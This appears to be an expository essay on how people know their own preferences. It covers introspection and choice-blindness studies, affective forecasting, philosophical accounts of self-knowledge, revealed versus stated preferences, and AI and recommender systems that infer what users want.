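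In one demonstration, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, and many seemed to find the question bizarre.

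People also named influences that made no difference. In another demonstration, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the description said it made the scene more moving.

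Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows then compared people's explanations with strangers' guesses. They gave women a job applicant's file and varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced them. Strangers who hadn't seen the file guessed how much each fact would influence them. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the strangers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the women's correlation was −0.31, and the strangers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common-sense theories. They proposed that an explanation should count as evidence of introspection only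 if it is more accurate than an observer's.

They admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data also found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), argue more generally that researchers have claimed unconscious influences based on weak tests of awareness. To test awareness fairly, researchers have to ask about the information the person actually used, soon after the decision, with questions sensitive enough to detect what she knows. Position may have affected the choice of stockings only because people looked at the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the last. Someone who said her pair felt smoother could then have been accurately reporting the comparison that decided her choice, without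 knowing why it came out that way.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had earlier argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report reliably on thoughts they are attending to, or were attending to a moment ago. A person looking at flats can say "too far from the station" as she thinks it. If someone asks her a month later why she generally likes the flats she likes, she has to work out an answer, and she will fill the gaps with theories about what people like in flats. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked the kind of question people answer worst.

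The best evidence that people know some of their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five studies, with 1,144 participants, tested what people knew about their own choices between homes to rent or between films. Each participant made 100 choices between two options described by nine features, then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting models to the participant's choices. The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists asked to predict the correlation for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

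Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to infer her weights accurately. These observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films, even though the participants weren't paid for accuracy. Observers who resembled the participant demographically did no better than those who didn't. So the participants seem to have known something they couldn't have learned from watching their own choices or from common sense.

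This doesn't contradict the stockings result. Morris and colleagues showed people a list of the features and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted accurate reports when the real influences are obvious and plausible, but not that people would be more accurate than well-informed observers. A person can probably give a fair account of how much she cares about size or location when choosing a home, but she is much less likely to notice that she preferred a flat because she saw it last.

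Her confidence is a poor guide to whether she is remembering a reason or inventing one, because the two can feel the same. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people confuse the contents of their minds, many of which they do know, with the processes that produced them. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but he had no idea how he had remembered that. People also rarely get feedback that would expose a mistaken explanation. An insomniac who blames stress can find some stress on any bad night, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can say that the stress exhausted him.

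The psychologist Emily Pronin later called this misplaced trust the introspection illusion. In her research, people judge whether others are biased by looking at their behavior, but judge themselves by looking for biased motives in their own thoughts. Because people are usually unaware of their biases, they find no such motives and conclude that they are impartial.

### When explaining a preference changes it

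Looking for reasons can also change the preference itself. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 female students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, believing nobody would read their answers. The rest wrote about their degree and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and, with nobody watching, chose one to take home.

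Twenty of the 21 students who had written about their degree chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had analysed their reasons. A researcher reached 40 of the students by telephone about three and a half weeks later. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters, by roughly half a standard deviation. The satisfaction measure combined how much they liked the poster, how much they would sell it for, and whether they still had it, had hung it up and planned to keep it.

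Wilson and colleagues think that the good points of a humorous poster are easier to put into words than those of a Monet. The students who analysed their reasons listed more good points than bad ones for the humorous posters. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these students adopted the preference their lists implied, then returned to their usual taste once the posters were on their walls and they had stopped analysing them. But only six of the students reached by telephone had both analysed their reasons and taken a humorous poster. Students who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting were also somewhat less satisfied than those who chose one without analysing their reasons, which a switch to the wrong poster can't explain. The explanation may be right, but the study is too small to establish it.

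Earlier experiments by two of the same researchers had similar results. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that among 49 students rating strawberry jams, those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. In a second experiment, 243 students rated courses they could take. Disagreeing with experts about jam is weak evidence of a mistake, since there's nothing wrong with liking a jam that experts dislike. The poster study is more persuasive because it used the students' own later satisfaction as the standard.

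These findings don't mean that people should avoid thinking about what they want. Analysing reasons mainly affected students who had taken few art courses. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that people who concentrate on a feeling without trying to explain it don't disrupt it in the same way. They expect analysing reasons to cause little trouble with can openers, because the reasons people can state for liking one are mostly the real ones. The practical danger in mapping a person's preferences is asking for her reasons first. She may then report a sincere preference that lasts only as long as those reasons are fresh in her mind.

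### Accepting a choice one did not make

What people say they want is harder to check than the reasons they give, because researchers usually have no independent record of what a person wants. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to get around this problem. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. He then handed her a photograph and asked her to explain her choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter secretly handed over the face the participant had turned down.

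Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting swaps they mentioned in the interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. Having unlimited time to look at two clearly different faces didn't help much. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others cited a feature of the face they had actually chosen, such as a smile, that was missing from the photograph they were holding. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

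Other studies have repeated the finding, though detection rates vary considerably. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the changes that researchers made to their answers on a rating scale. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87 adolescents pointed out only about one change in ten at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Making the question more relevant to them made almost no difference.

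A serious objection is that people may notice a swap without saying so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 64 people in total, that used a computer version of the task. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs and pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten people had never mentioned a swap, and nine of them explained that they had thought it was part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on swaps that they didn't report.

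The second experiment used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original study. The 23 participants later picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, so some of them may really have missed the rest. Their pupils still widened, but pupils can react to something a person never consciously notices. Each session also had eight swaps instead of three, which made the trick easier to spot. And a participant who learns afterwards that some photographs were swapped can partly guess which ones by asking herself which of the two she likes. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that his own interviews had ruled out that people were merely afraid to say something odd was going on. Politeness and confusion probably explain a good part of choice blindness, though less of it with faces than with other photographs.

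Even the part that is real shows less about what people want than it may seem to. Someone who accepts the wrong photograph has lost track of which of two strangers she slightly preferred several seconds ago, but she may have known when she pointed. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported swaps more often when they had been confident in their choice. However, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found in 2012 that 69% of 160 people accepted at least one of two reversed answers on a survey of moral attitudes, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said. This is harder to dismiss, but people can tick a box about a moral principle without having thought about it much. They might still notice if someone reversed a view they had defended for years.

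False feedback can also change what a person wants afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people in these experiments often come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. When Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose between the same faces again, the participants became more likely to pick the face they had originally turned down. If an AI system tells someone that she has always preferred quiet holidays, she may therefore agree partly because she was told so. This is one reason "that sounds like me" is a weak test of a reconstruction.

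### How a person will feel

People often choose one option over another because they expect it to make them happier. Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts. People generally know which events will please them and which will hurt, but they tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel and for how long. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who did much of the early research, called this the impact bias.

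In a 1998 study by Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors at the University of Texas expected to be much happier in the years after getting tenure than in the years after being denied it. But former assistant professors who had been granted or denied tenure within the past five years were about equally happy. The forecasts and the reports of actual happiness came from different people, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

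Paul Eastwick and colleagues avoided this problem in *Mispredicting Distress Following Romantic Breakup* (2008). They followed students in relationships for nine months and regularly asked them how upset they would be if the relationship ended. For the 26 students whose relationships ended, the researchers compared each student's forecast with that student's later reports. On average, these students had expected to be considerably more upset than they were, mainly because they overestimated how bad the first weeks would be. Students who were more in love made larger errors.

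There are two main explanations. One is that people think too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be going on. Wilson and colleagues found in 2000 that college football fans made more moderate forecasts about the effect of a win or loss if they first described what else they would be doing in the days afterwards. The other is that people underestimate how well they will come to terms with a disappointment. Someone who loses a job finds reasons to think it never suited her, and she doesn't foresee this because the process works best when she isn't aware of it.

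Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the bias comes from how researchers word their questions. If they ask someone how she will feel if her candidate loses, she will probably take it to mean how she will feel *about* the loss. If they later ask how happy she is in general, her answer will be milder because the loss is only one thing in her life. When Levine and colleagues asked about the event both times, most of the overestimation disappeared. Wilson and Gilbert replied that other studies had asked clear questions and still found the bias, so its size is in dispute. Even when people exaggerate, those who expect to feel worse than others tend to feel worse, although the relationship is modest.

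Someone who exaggerates how much an outcome will affect her happiness may still rank her options correctly. Suppose she expects her happiness to be 8 out of 10 if she gets a promotion and 3 if she doesn't, when the true figures would be 6 and 5. She is right that she would be happier with the promotion. But if the extra work that came with it lowered her happiness by 2 points, she would still expect to be happier with the promotion, when in fact she would be less happy. Forecasting errors therefore do the most damage when a person has to decide how much to give up for something. They also matter only to the extent that she is seeking happiness. Nadia could be right that phoning her father won't cheer her up and still prefer to phone him.

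### How a person knows what she wants

This evidence doesn't settle how a person knows that she wants something. Philosophers have proposed several answers, with different implications for whether an observer could know it just as well.

According to the inner detection account, which D. M. Armstrong defended in the 1960s, the mind has a mechanism that detects its own states, much as the eyes detect objects. When Nadia wants to go to dinner, the want causes her to believe that she has it. The mechanism can fail, as eyesight can. On this account, her authority about her wants is the same in kind as an observer's. She has a way of detecting them that nobody else has, but a good enough brain scanner could in principle match it. Sydney Shoemaker objected that, if this were right, a perfectly rational person whose mechanism was broken could have all the usual desires and not know what they were.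 He thought such a person was impossible, since acting rationally on a desire already seems to involve some awareness of it.

Peter Carruthers denies in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that there is any such detector for desires and decisions. He argues that people understand themselves with the same faculty they use to understand others, by interpreting their own behavior, feelings, mental images and inner speech. The interpretation happens so fast that it feels like direct knowledge. His main evidence is confabulated reasons, which show people misinterpreting themselves without noticing that they are interpreting. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues saw every choice and still did worse than the participants, but Carruthers can explain this because the participants had also heard their own inner speech and felt a twinge of dislike at the sight of a tiny kitchen. On his account,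 a person usually knows her wants better than others do because she has more evidence, so a system with as much evidence could do as well, or better if its interpretation were less biased by self-flattery.

*Knowing What One Wants* (Lawlor, 2009) also treats self-knowledge as inference, but it is about cases where a person has to work at finding out what they want. In one example, a woman wondering whether she wants another child catches herself lingering over her son's old baby clothes. She imagines holding a newborn and notices how she reacts. She tells herself that she wants another baby, and sees whether the thought settles her or feels false. From these reactions she infers what she wants. The research on affective forecasting bears on this method less than it seems to, because a thrill at the thought of a baby may be a bad forecast of life with one and still be good evidence that she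 wants one now.

The fourth account starts from a point Gareth Evans made about belief in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). When someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider whether there will be one, rather than examining your own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because you answer a question about your mind by answering one about something outside it. Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), extends the idea to desire. To find out whether she wants to go to dinner, Nadia asks herself whether it would be a good way to spend the evening. She thinks about the company and the food, concludes that it would be, and so comes to believe that she wants to go. Since people usually want what they find desirable, this gives her the right answer most of the time.

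People can't always infer what they want from what seems desirable. A depressed man can see that a walk in the park would be pleasant and have no desire to take one, and a smoker can want a cigarette while seeing nothing good about it. Byrne accepts that other evidence can override the inference. The smoker learns of his craving by feeling it, and the depressed man may learn of his indifference by noticing that he is still in bed at noon. Each account is probably right about some wants. People feel cravings, interpret moods and consider whether a job is worth taking, and there is no obvious reason these should all work the same way.

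### Settling a preference by deciding

Byrne holds that considering whether something is worth wanting is a reliable way to find out about a desire that already exists. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that it can also help determine what a person wants. She can ask what she wants as an observer would, by looking at the evidence about herself, or as someone who has to make up her mind, in which case the answer depends on what she concludes.

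Suppose a system with years of Nadia's data predicts that she will say she wants to watch the series. The prediction may be well founded, but it doesn't help her decide whether to phone her father instead. To decide, she has to consider how long it has been since they spoke and whether he'll be in a mood to talk. If she concludes that the call matters more, and this conclusion governs what she wants, then she prefers to phone him, and she knows this because she has just settled it. The system could have predicted her conclusion, even with more certainty than she had, but its prediction couldn't have made it true that she prefers to phone, as her decision did.

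This is first-person authority in its strongest form, and an observer couldn't gain it through better evidence. It doesn't require a person to be infallible or to have a special view of her own mind. Moran illustrates its absence with someone in psychoanalysis who comes to believe, on her analyst's evidence, that she feels betrayed by her brother. She may be right, but if she thinks about her brother and doesn't see anything he did as a betrayal, she knows of her feeling only as the analyst does. She can report that she has the feeling, but she can't express it as her own view of her brother.

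Deciding can also fill some of the gaps in a person's ranking. The would-be lawyer who had no preference between law and music may commit herself to law, and from then on prefer it. Ruth Chang argues that such a commitment can itself give a person a reason to favour one option when her existing reasons don't settle the matter. A map that showed a gap between the two careers before she committed was correct at the time. Further study of her past would not have revealed a preference, because she had not yet formed one.

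The authority covers preferences that depend on a person's judgement of what is worth doing. Career choices, priorities between work and family, promises, political causes and many everyday plans are usually of this kind. The authority does not cover hunger, cravings, sexual attraction, or whether coriander tastes of soap. Deciding to stop eating meat, for example, doesn't make a man stop liking bacon. It also does not cover facts that a person's decision cannot change, such as why she chose her last flat, what she wanted ten years ago, or how happy a promotion will make her. What she says about any of these is evidence, and an observer with better evidence can correct her.

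Many preferences are mixed. How much Nadia likes the gym depends partly on her view that exercise is good for her, which she can reconsider, and partly on how tired she is, which she can't change by reconsidering. She may also be wrong to think she has settled what she prefers. If she concludes on Monday that calling her father matters more than television, and then watches the series every evening for a month, either her conclusion never determined what she wanted or she has been acting against her own preference, and she could not have learned which by introspecting on Monday.

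## Where stated preferences and actual choices differ

Choices can mislead an observer as badly as words can, usually for different reasons. Still, if Nadia says that the call to her father matters more and then spends a month watching the series, many economists would go by her choices, because she gives up the chance to make the call when she spends an evening on the series, but gives up nothing by saying that the call matters.

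### Testing choices for consistency

According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone partly in response to critics such as Lionel Robbins, who thought utility too private and introspective for science.

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, and she would always like a little more of something, she reveals that she strictly prefers the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

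Suppose a shopper has £10 a week to spend on packets of coffee and tea.

| | Coffee | Tea | What she buys | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and spent the remaining £2 on more coffee. She didn't, so she must prefer the week 1 basket. In week 2 she could have bought the week 1 basket and spent the remaining £2 on more tea, but she didn't, so she must prefer the week 2 basket. No utility function that rises with the amount of coffee and tea can explain both purchases. If she had instead bought four coffees and three teas in week 1, and three coffees and four teas in week 2, there would be no contradiction, because each basket would have cost £11 in the other week, more than she could afford.

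Comparing two baskets at a time can miss longer cycles, in which a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem covers these cycles. It says that a continuous and increasing utility function can explain a set of purchases if and only if they contain no revealed-preference cycle with a strict preference in it (as stated in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). The function must be increasing because otherwise an economist could explain any purchases by supposing that the shopper was indifferent between everything.

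The test assumes that the shopper's preferences stayed the same and that the baskets were all she cared about. She could fail it without being irrational, for example if she had tea-drinking guests in week 1. Passing shows only that some utility function fits her choices, and many others will fit too.

### What else a choice depends on

Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices themselves, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is someone who always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small piece and a medium one, she takes the small one. When her host adds a large piece, she takes the medium one. She seems to have reversed her preference, but she followed the same rule of good manners both times.

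The available options can also change what a person believes. In 1957, Luce and Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. Sen's explanation is that the longer menu gives the diner information about the kitchen, since one that offers frog's legs can probably cook a good steak.

Duties cause similar problems. If Bonnie stayed at home because she had promised to babysit, an observer who didn't know about the promise might wrongly expect her to stay in on her next free evening too.

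One reply to Sen is that the observer has described the options in too little detail. Taking the largest piece on the plate is a different option from taking the same piece when there is a larger one beside it. Once the description includes this difference, the inconsistency disappears. But if observers may add any feature they like, they can make any choices consistent, including the coffee and tea purchases. To decide which features matter, they need to know what the person cares about, which is the kind of outside information Sen said they would need. This is a practical problem for anyone who builds a model from purchase records, which rarely include what else was on the shelf or whom the shopper was buying for.

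### Answers that cost nothing

The best-measured problem with stated preferences is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies. On average, the stated amount was 2.6 times the real one, but a few extreme results, including one ratio of 25, raised the average. The median ratio of 1.35 better represents the typical comparison.

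*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of only 21% across 77 studies, but they left out public goods, which people don't normally buy and may find harder to price.

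The bias also seems to grow with the amount. In one of Murphy and colleagues' models, people who say they would pay $10 really pay about $10, while those who say $32.50 pay about half that. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more overstatement for expensive products. They had predicted this because a budget limits what people really pay but not what they say they would pay. So a person's answers may rank similar, cheap goods correctly but exaggerate how much she would give up for an expensive one.

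It isn't clear that asking people to choose works better than asking them to name a price. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when studies used choices, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers inferred a price from hypothetical choices among products. The two analyses also classify a yes-or-no question about a fixed price differently. Murphy and colleagues count it as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. Hypothetical choices are still closer to stated preferences than to purchases because they have no consequences.

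People also give answers that make them look good. Someone may tell an interviewer that she would pay to protect a wetland because refusing would sound mean. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence of more bias for public goods, which would fit this explanation, but the result depended on the statistical model. Their data can't separate the effect of wanting approval from the effect of not having to pay. People seek approval through their choices too. A man who orders a salad because his colleagues are watching may still want chips.

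### Written instructions compared with examples

A person who sincerely states a preference may still leave out most of what matters. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent books one with an extremely long layover, but she would have ruled out such layovers if she had thought of them. Their experiment tested whether an AI can learn more from what people write or from what they choose.

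Each participant first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI how they would like it to choose for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they chose between lotteries in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the AI. Participants had a financial reason to take both tasks seriously, since a bonus could depend on choices the AI made for them. The researchers excluded people who wrote useless prompts or pasted text into them, which left 267 participants.

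Some pairs were easy because one lottery was clearly better or worth much more on average. Others were hard, and a third group tested for known departures from expected utility. For example, a person might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, so someone who maximised expected utility would choose the same prize in both pairs.

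The AI was Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also fitted a standard economic model to each person's first 13 choices, using one number for risk aversion and allowing for random error.

| Predictor | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| AI with no information about the person | 65% |
| AI with the person's own prompt | 71% |
| AI with a prompt that another AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
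| AI with the 13 choices | 74% |
| Standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The advantage of choices over prompts was statistically clear but small, at less than half a question out of 13. The AI did no better than the economic model, and the one-point difference between them could easily be chance. The gains over the 65% that the AI could predict about anybody are more informative than the raw scores. Knowing the person's choices added nine points, and knowing her prompt added six.

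Given only two of a person's choices, the AI scored as well as it did on average with the prompts, as long as those choices came from the hard questions or the tests of expected utility. Two choices from the easy questions raised its score only to 68%, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mostly to how hard it is to put preferences into words. Prompts that Claude wrote from participants' choices were more than six times as long as the participants' own and did about as well as the choices themselves, so written instructions can convey the information. But this doesn't quite show that the participants knew it and failed to write it down, because Claude inferred it from their choices, not from their introspection. The result also depended on which AI wrote the prompts. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4,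 its prompts scored 71%, no better than the participants' own, although GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used the prompts Claude had written.

The results varied widely between people. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, prompts did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap was not significant among people who showed none of the departures from expected utility. Each departure lowered the score of a person's prompt by about 4.1 points and the score of her choices by about 2.6. A person who maximises expected utility can describe herself by saying how much risk she will accept, but one who treats certainty as special or gives extra weight to small chances has more to explain and may not know she does it.

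Participants also chose which of the two AIs should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not distinguishable from chance. Most of them (82%) picked the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the errors came mainly from their expectations. Those who chose the AI with their prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse for them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to judge a reconstruction by feel. But 13 questions are too few to show reliably which AI was better for a given person. When the two differed by one question, the "better" AI may just have been lucky, and even someone with perfect self-knowledge would often have picked the other.

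An AI given both a prompt stating a person's preferences and a record of her choices needs a way to decide which to follow when they conflict. The prompt and the choices led Claude to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of those cases. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt in 49% of the cases where the two led it to different predictions. A person who switched from Claude to GPT-5.4 might therefore find that the same instructions counted for less.

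This experiment gave choices an advantage, because the target was also a set of choices, of the same kind and made in the same half-hour. Accuracy also had a ceiling well below 100%, because several of the lotteries came from Agranov and Ortoleva, whose students often changed their answers when asked the same question again. If the target had been what participants would endorse on reflection, their prompts might have done better, but the experiment did not measure that.

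### When choices mislead

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that would explain a person's behaviour from those that represent her true interests. It lists five signs that the two may differ: the person chose passively, the options were complicated, she had little experience of them, someone was marketing them to her, or she had to weigh the present against the future. Most of its evidence comes from savings and pensions.

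Defaults have a very large effect on what people choose. At four companies where employees had to opt in to a retirement savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. New employees' views about retirement are unlikely to have differed that much, so enrolment mostly reflected the company's default. At another firm, where employees had to say yes or no by a deadline, the share who joined fell between the two, slightly closer to the figure for automatic enrolment. That share is better evidence of what employees wanted, because nearly all of them had to decide.

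A person with mistaken beliefs can choose the opposite of what she wants. In surveys, employees on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, although a single company's shares are usually much riskier. Someone who keeps all her savings in her employer's shares may therefore want safety and be wrong about where to find it, even though her choice looks like a taste for risk.

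Experience corrects some mistakes. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years, which reflects inexperience rather than a preference for paying late fees. People have much less chance to learn this way when saving for retirement or choosing a career.

Lapses of self-control are clearest when people say they want to act differently. Two-thirds of employees who answered a survey at one company said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would save more within two months, but almost none did. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but started again.

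Beshears and colleagues explain the pattern with a calculation. Suppose an investment lowers a person's utility by 4 units when she makes it and raises it by 6 in the next period, and she counts everything after today at half its value. When she plans it in advance, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so the investment is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and she intends to make it. When the day comes, the loss counts in full, so the investment is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and she doesn't make it. Her choices can also conflict with each other. If she could commit in advance, she would choose to invest, and an observer would infer the opposite preference from the one he would infer on the day.

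Constraints can be just as misleading. A woman who rents a damp flat an hour from work may prefer it only to the two others she could afford. The shopping test allows for prices and income because the economist records them. But an observer may not know that she has no car, or that another landlord turned her down.

### When people use something more and like it less

Online platforms depend heavily on revealed preference. They predict what a user will click on, watch or reply to, and show her more of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this with a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl out of kindness, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

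In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of the user. She looks at one item after another. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants to continue. Once it has had enough, it gains nothing more from the content. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, and whenever it does, she moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness". If v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is interested, and W is what she could have gained by doing something else in that time, then:

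expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the time when system 2 wants to be there, and the second covers the time after it would rather have left. More moreish content adds to the length of the session and subtracts from its benefit. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results look like this:

| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Benefit |
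|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The last two feeds both produce sessions of eight items, but one benefits the user four times as much as the other. A platform that measured only session length couldn't tell them apart, even if its only goal were her welfare. If it kept making the original feed more moreish, sessions would grow to about ten items. Her expected benefit would then fall below zero, and system 2, which decides whether she visits at all, would make her quit "cold turkey".

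The model shows that some behaviour is better evidence of what a person wants than other behaviour. If system 2's preferences are the real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume but don't prove, a decision to delete an app reveals more about what a person wants than another twenty minutes of scrolling. Long sessions aren't necessarily bad, though, since content can become more moreish and more valuable at once.

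In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for a gap between stated preferences and actual choices on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as which tweets a user would reply to or linger over. The researchers then asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, without sorting the tweets by source.

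Although Twitter used extensive data about users' behaviour to select tweets, users rated its selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, which were chosen without any prediction. They rated the *political* tweets that Twitter selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. Twitter's political selections also expressed considerably more anger and made users angrier. Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with its ranking than without it.

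Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets according to each user's answers. The new list was less angry and less partisan and made users happier, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A user who wants fewer insults aimed at her own party has stated a real preference, but she might not endorse the list if she thought about what it left out.

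Half of the tweets available for re-ranking in the audit came from Twitter's own selection, the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only about two weeks. Both effects on users' ratings were small. The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can diverge, especially over politics, but weak evidence about how much better a feed based on stated preferences would be.

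### Which evidence deserves more weight

It makes more sense to treat a person's words and choices as effects of her preferences, each with other causes as well, than to define her preferences as either one. Both definitions rule out mistakes that people plainly make. If a preference is whatever a person chooses, then every smoker who fails to quit prefers to smoke, and nobody can choose by mistake. Defining it as whatever she says would mean that a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight really does want it, even with a layover, and that nobody can describe her own wishes badly.

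Choices deserve more weight when a person has made them often and actively, understood the options, and soon found out how they turned out, as with weekly groceries. The observer also needs to know what else she could have chosen. Choices are especially useful for predicting what she will choose next in a similar situation, or when she would struggle to put her preference into words, as many people did with lotteries.

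What a person says she wants deserves more weight when she has never faced a comparable choice, such as whether to move abroad. The same is true when a default, a shortage of money or a false belief explains what she did, or when she has repeatedly tried to stop doing it. Her confidence in a choice helps a little in judging whether it reflects what she wants. Beshears and colleagues report that people who chose cheap index funds were more confident in their choice than people who chose expensive ones. She may be the only one who can say that she took the small piece of cake to be polite. But her account will be more reliable if the question is specific and she would lose something by answering insincerely.

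When a person's stated preferences and actual choices conflict, an observer can look for a choice the person makes in advance. Suppose Nadia says she wants to call her father but has spent a month watching a series instead, and she could set her television to stay off until eight so that she has time to call him first. Setting it would support what she says she wants. If she kept refusing, the month of watching would count for more, though she might also refuse because she wrongly expects to call him without the setting.

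## Why behaviour alone does not fix a utility function

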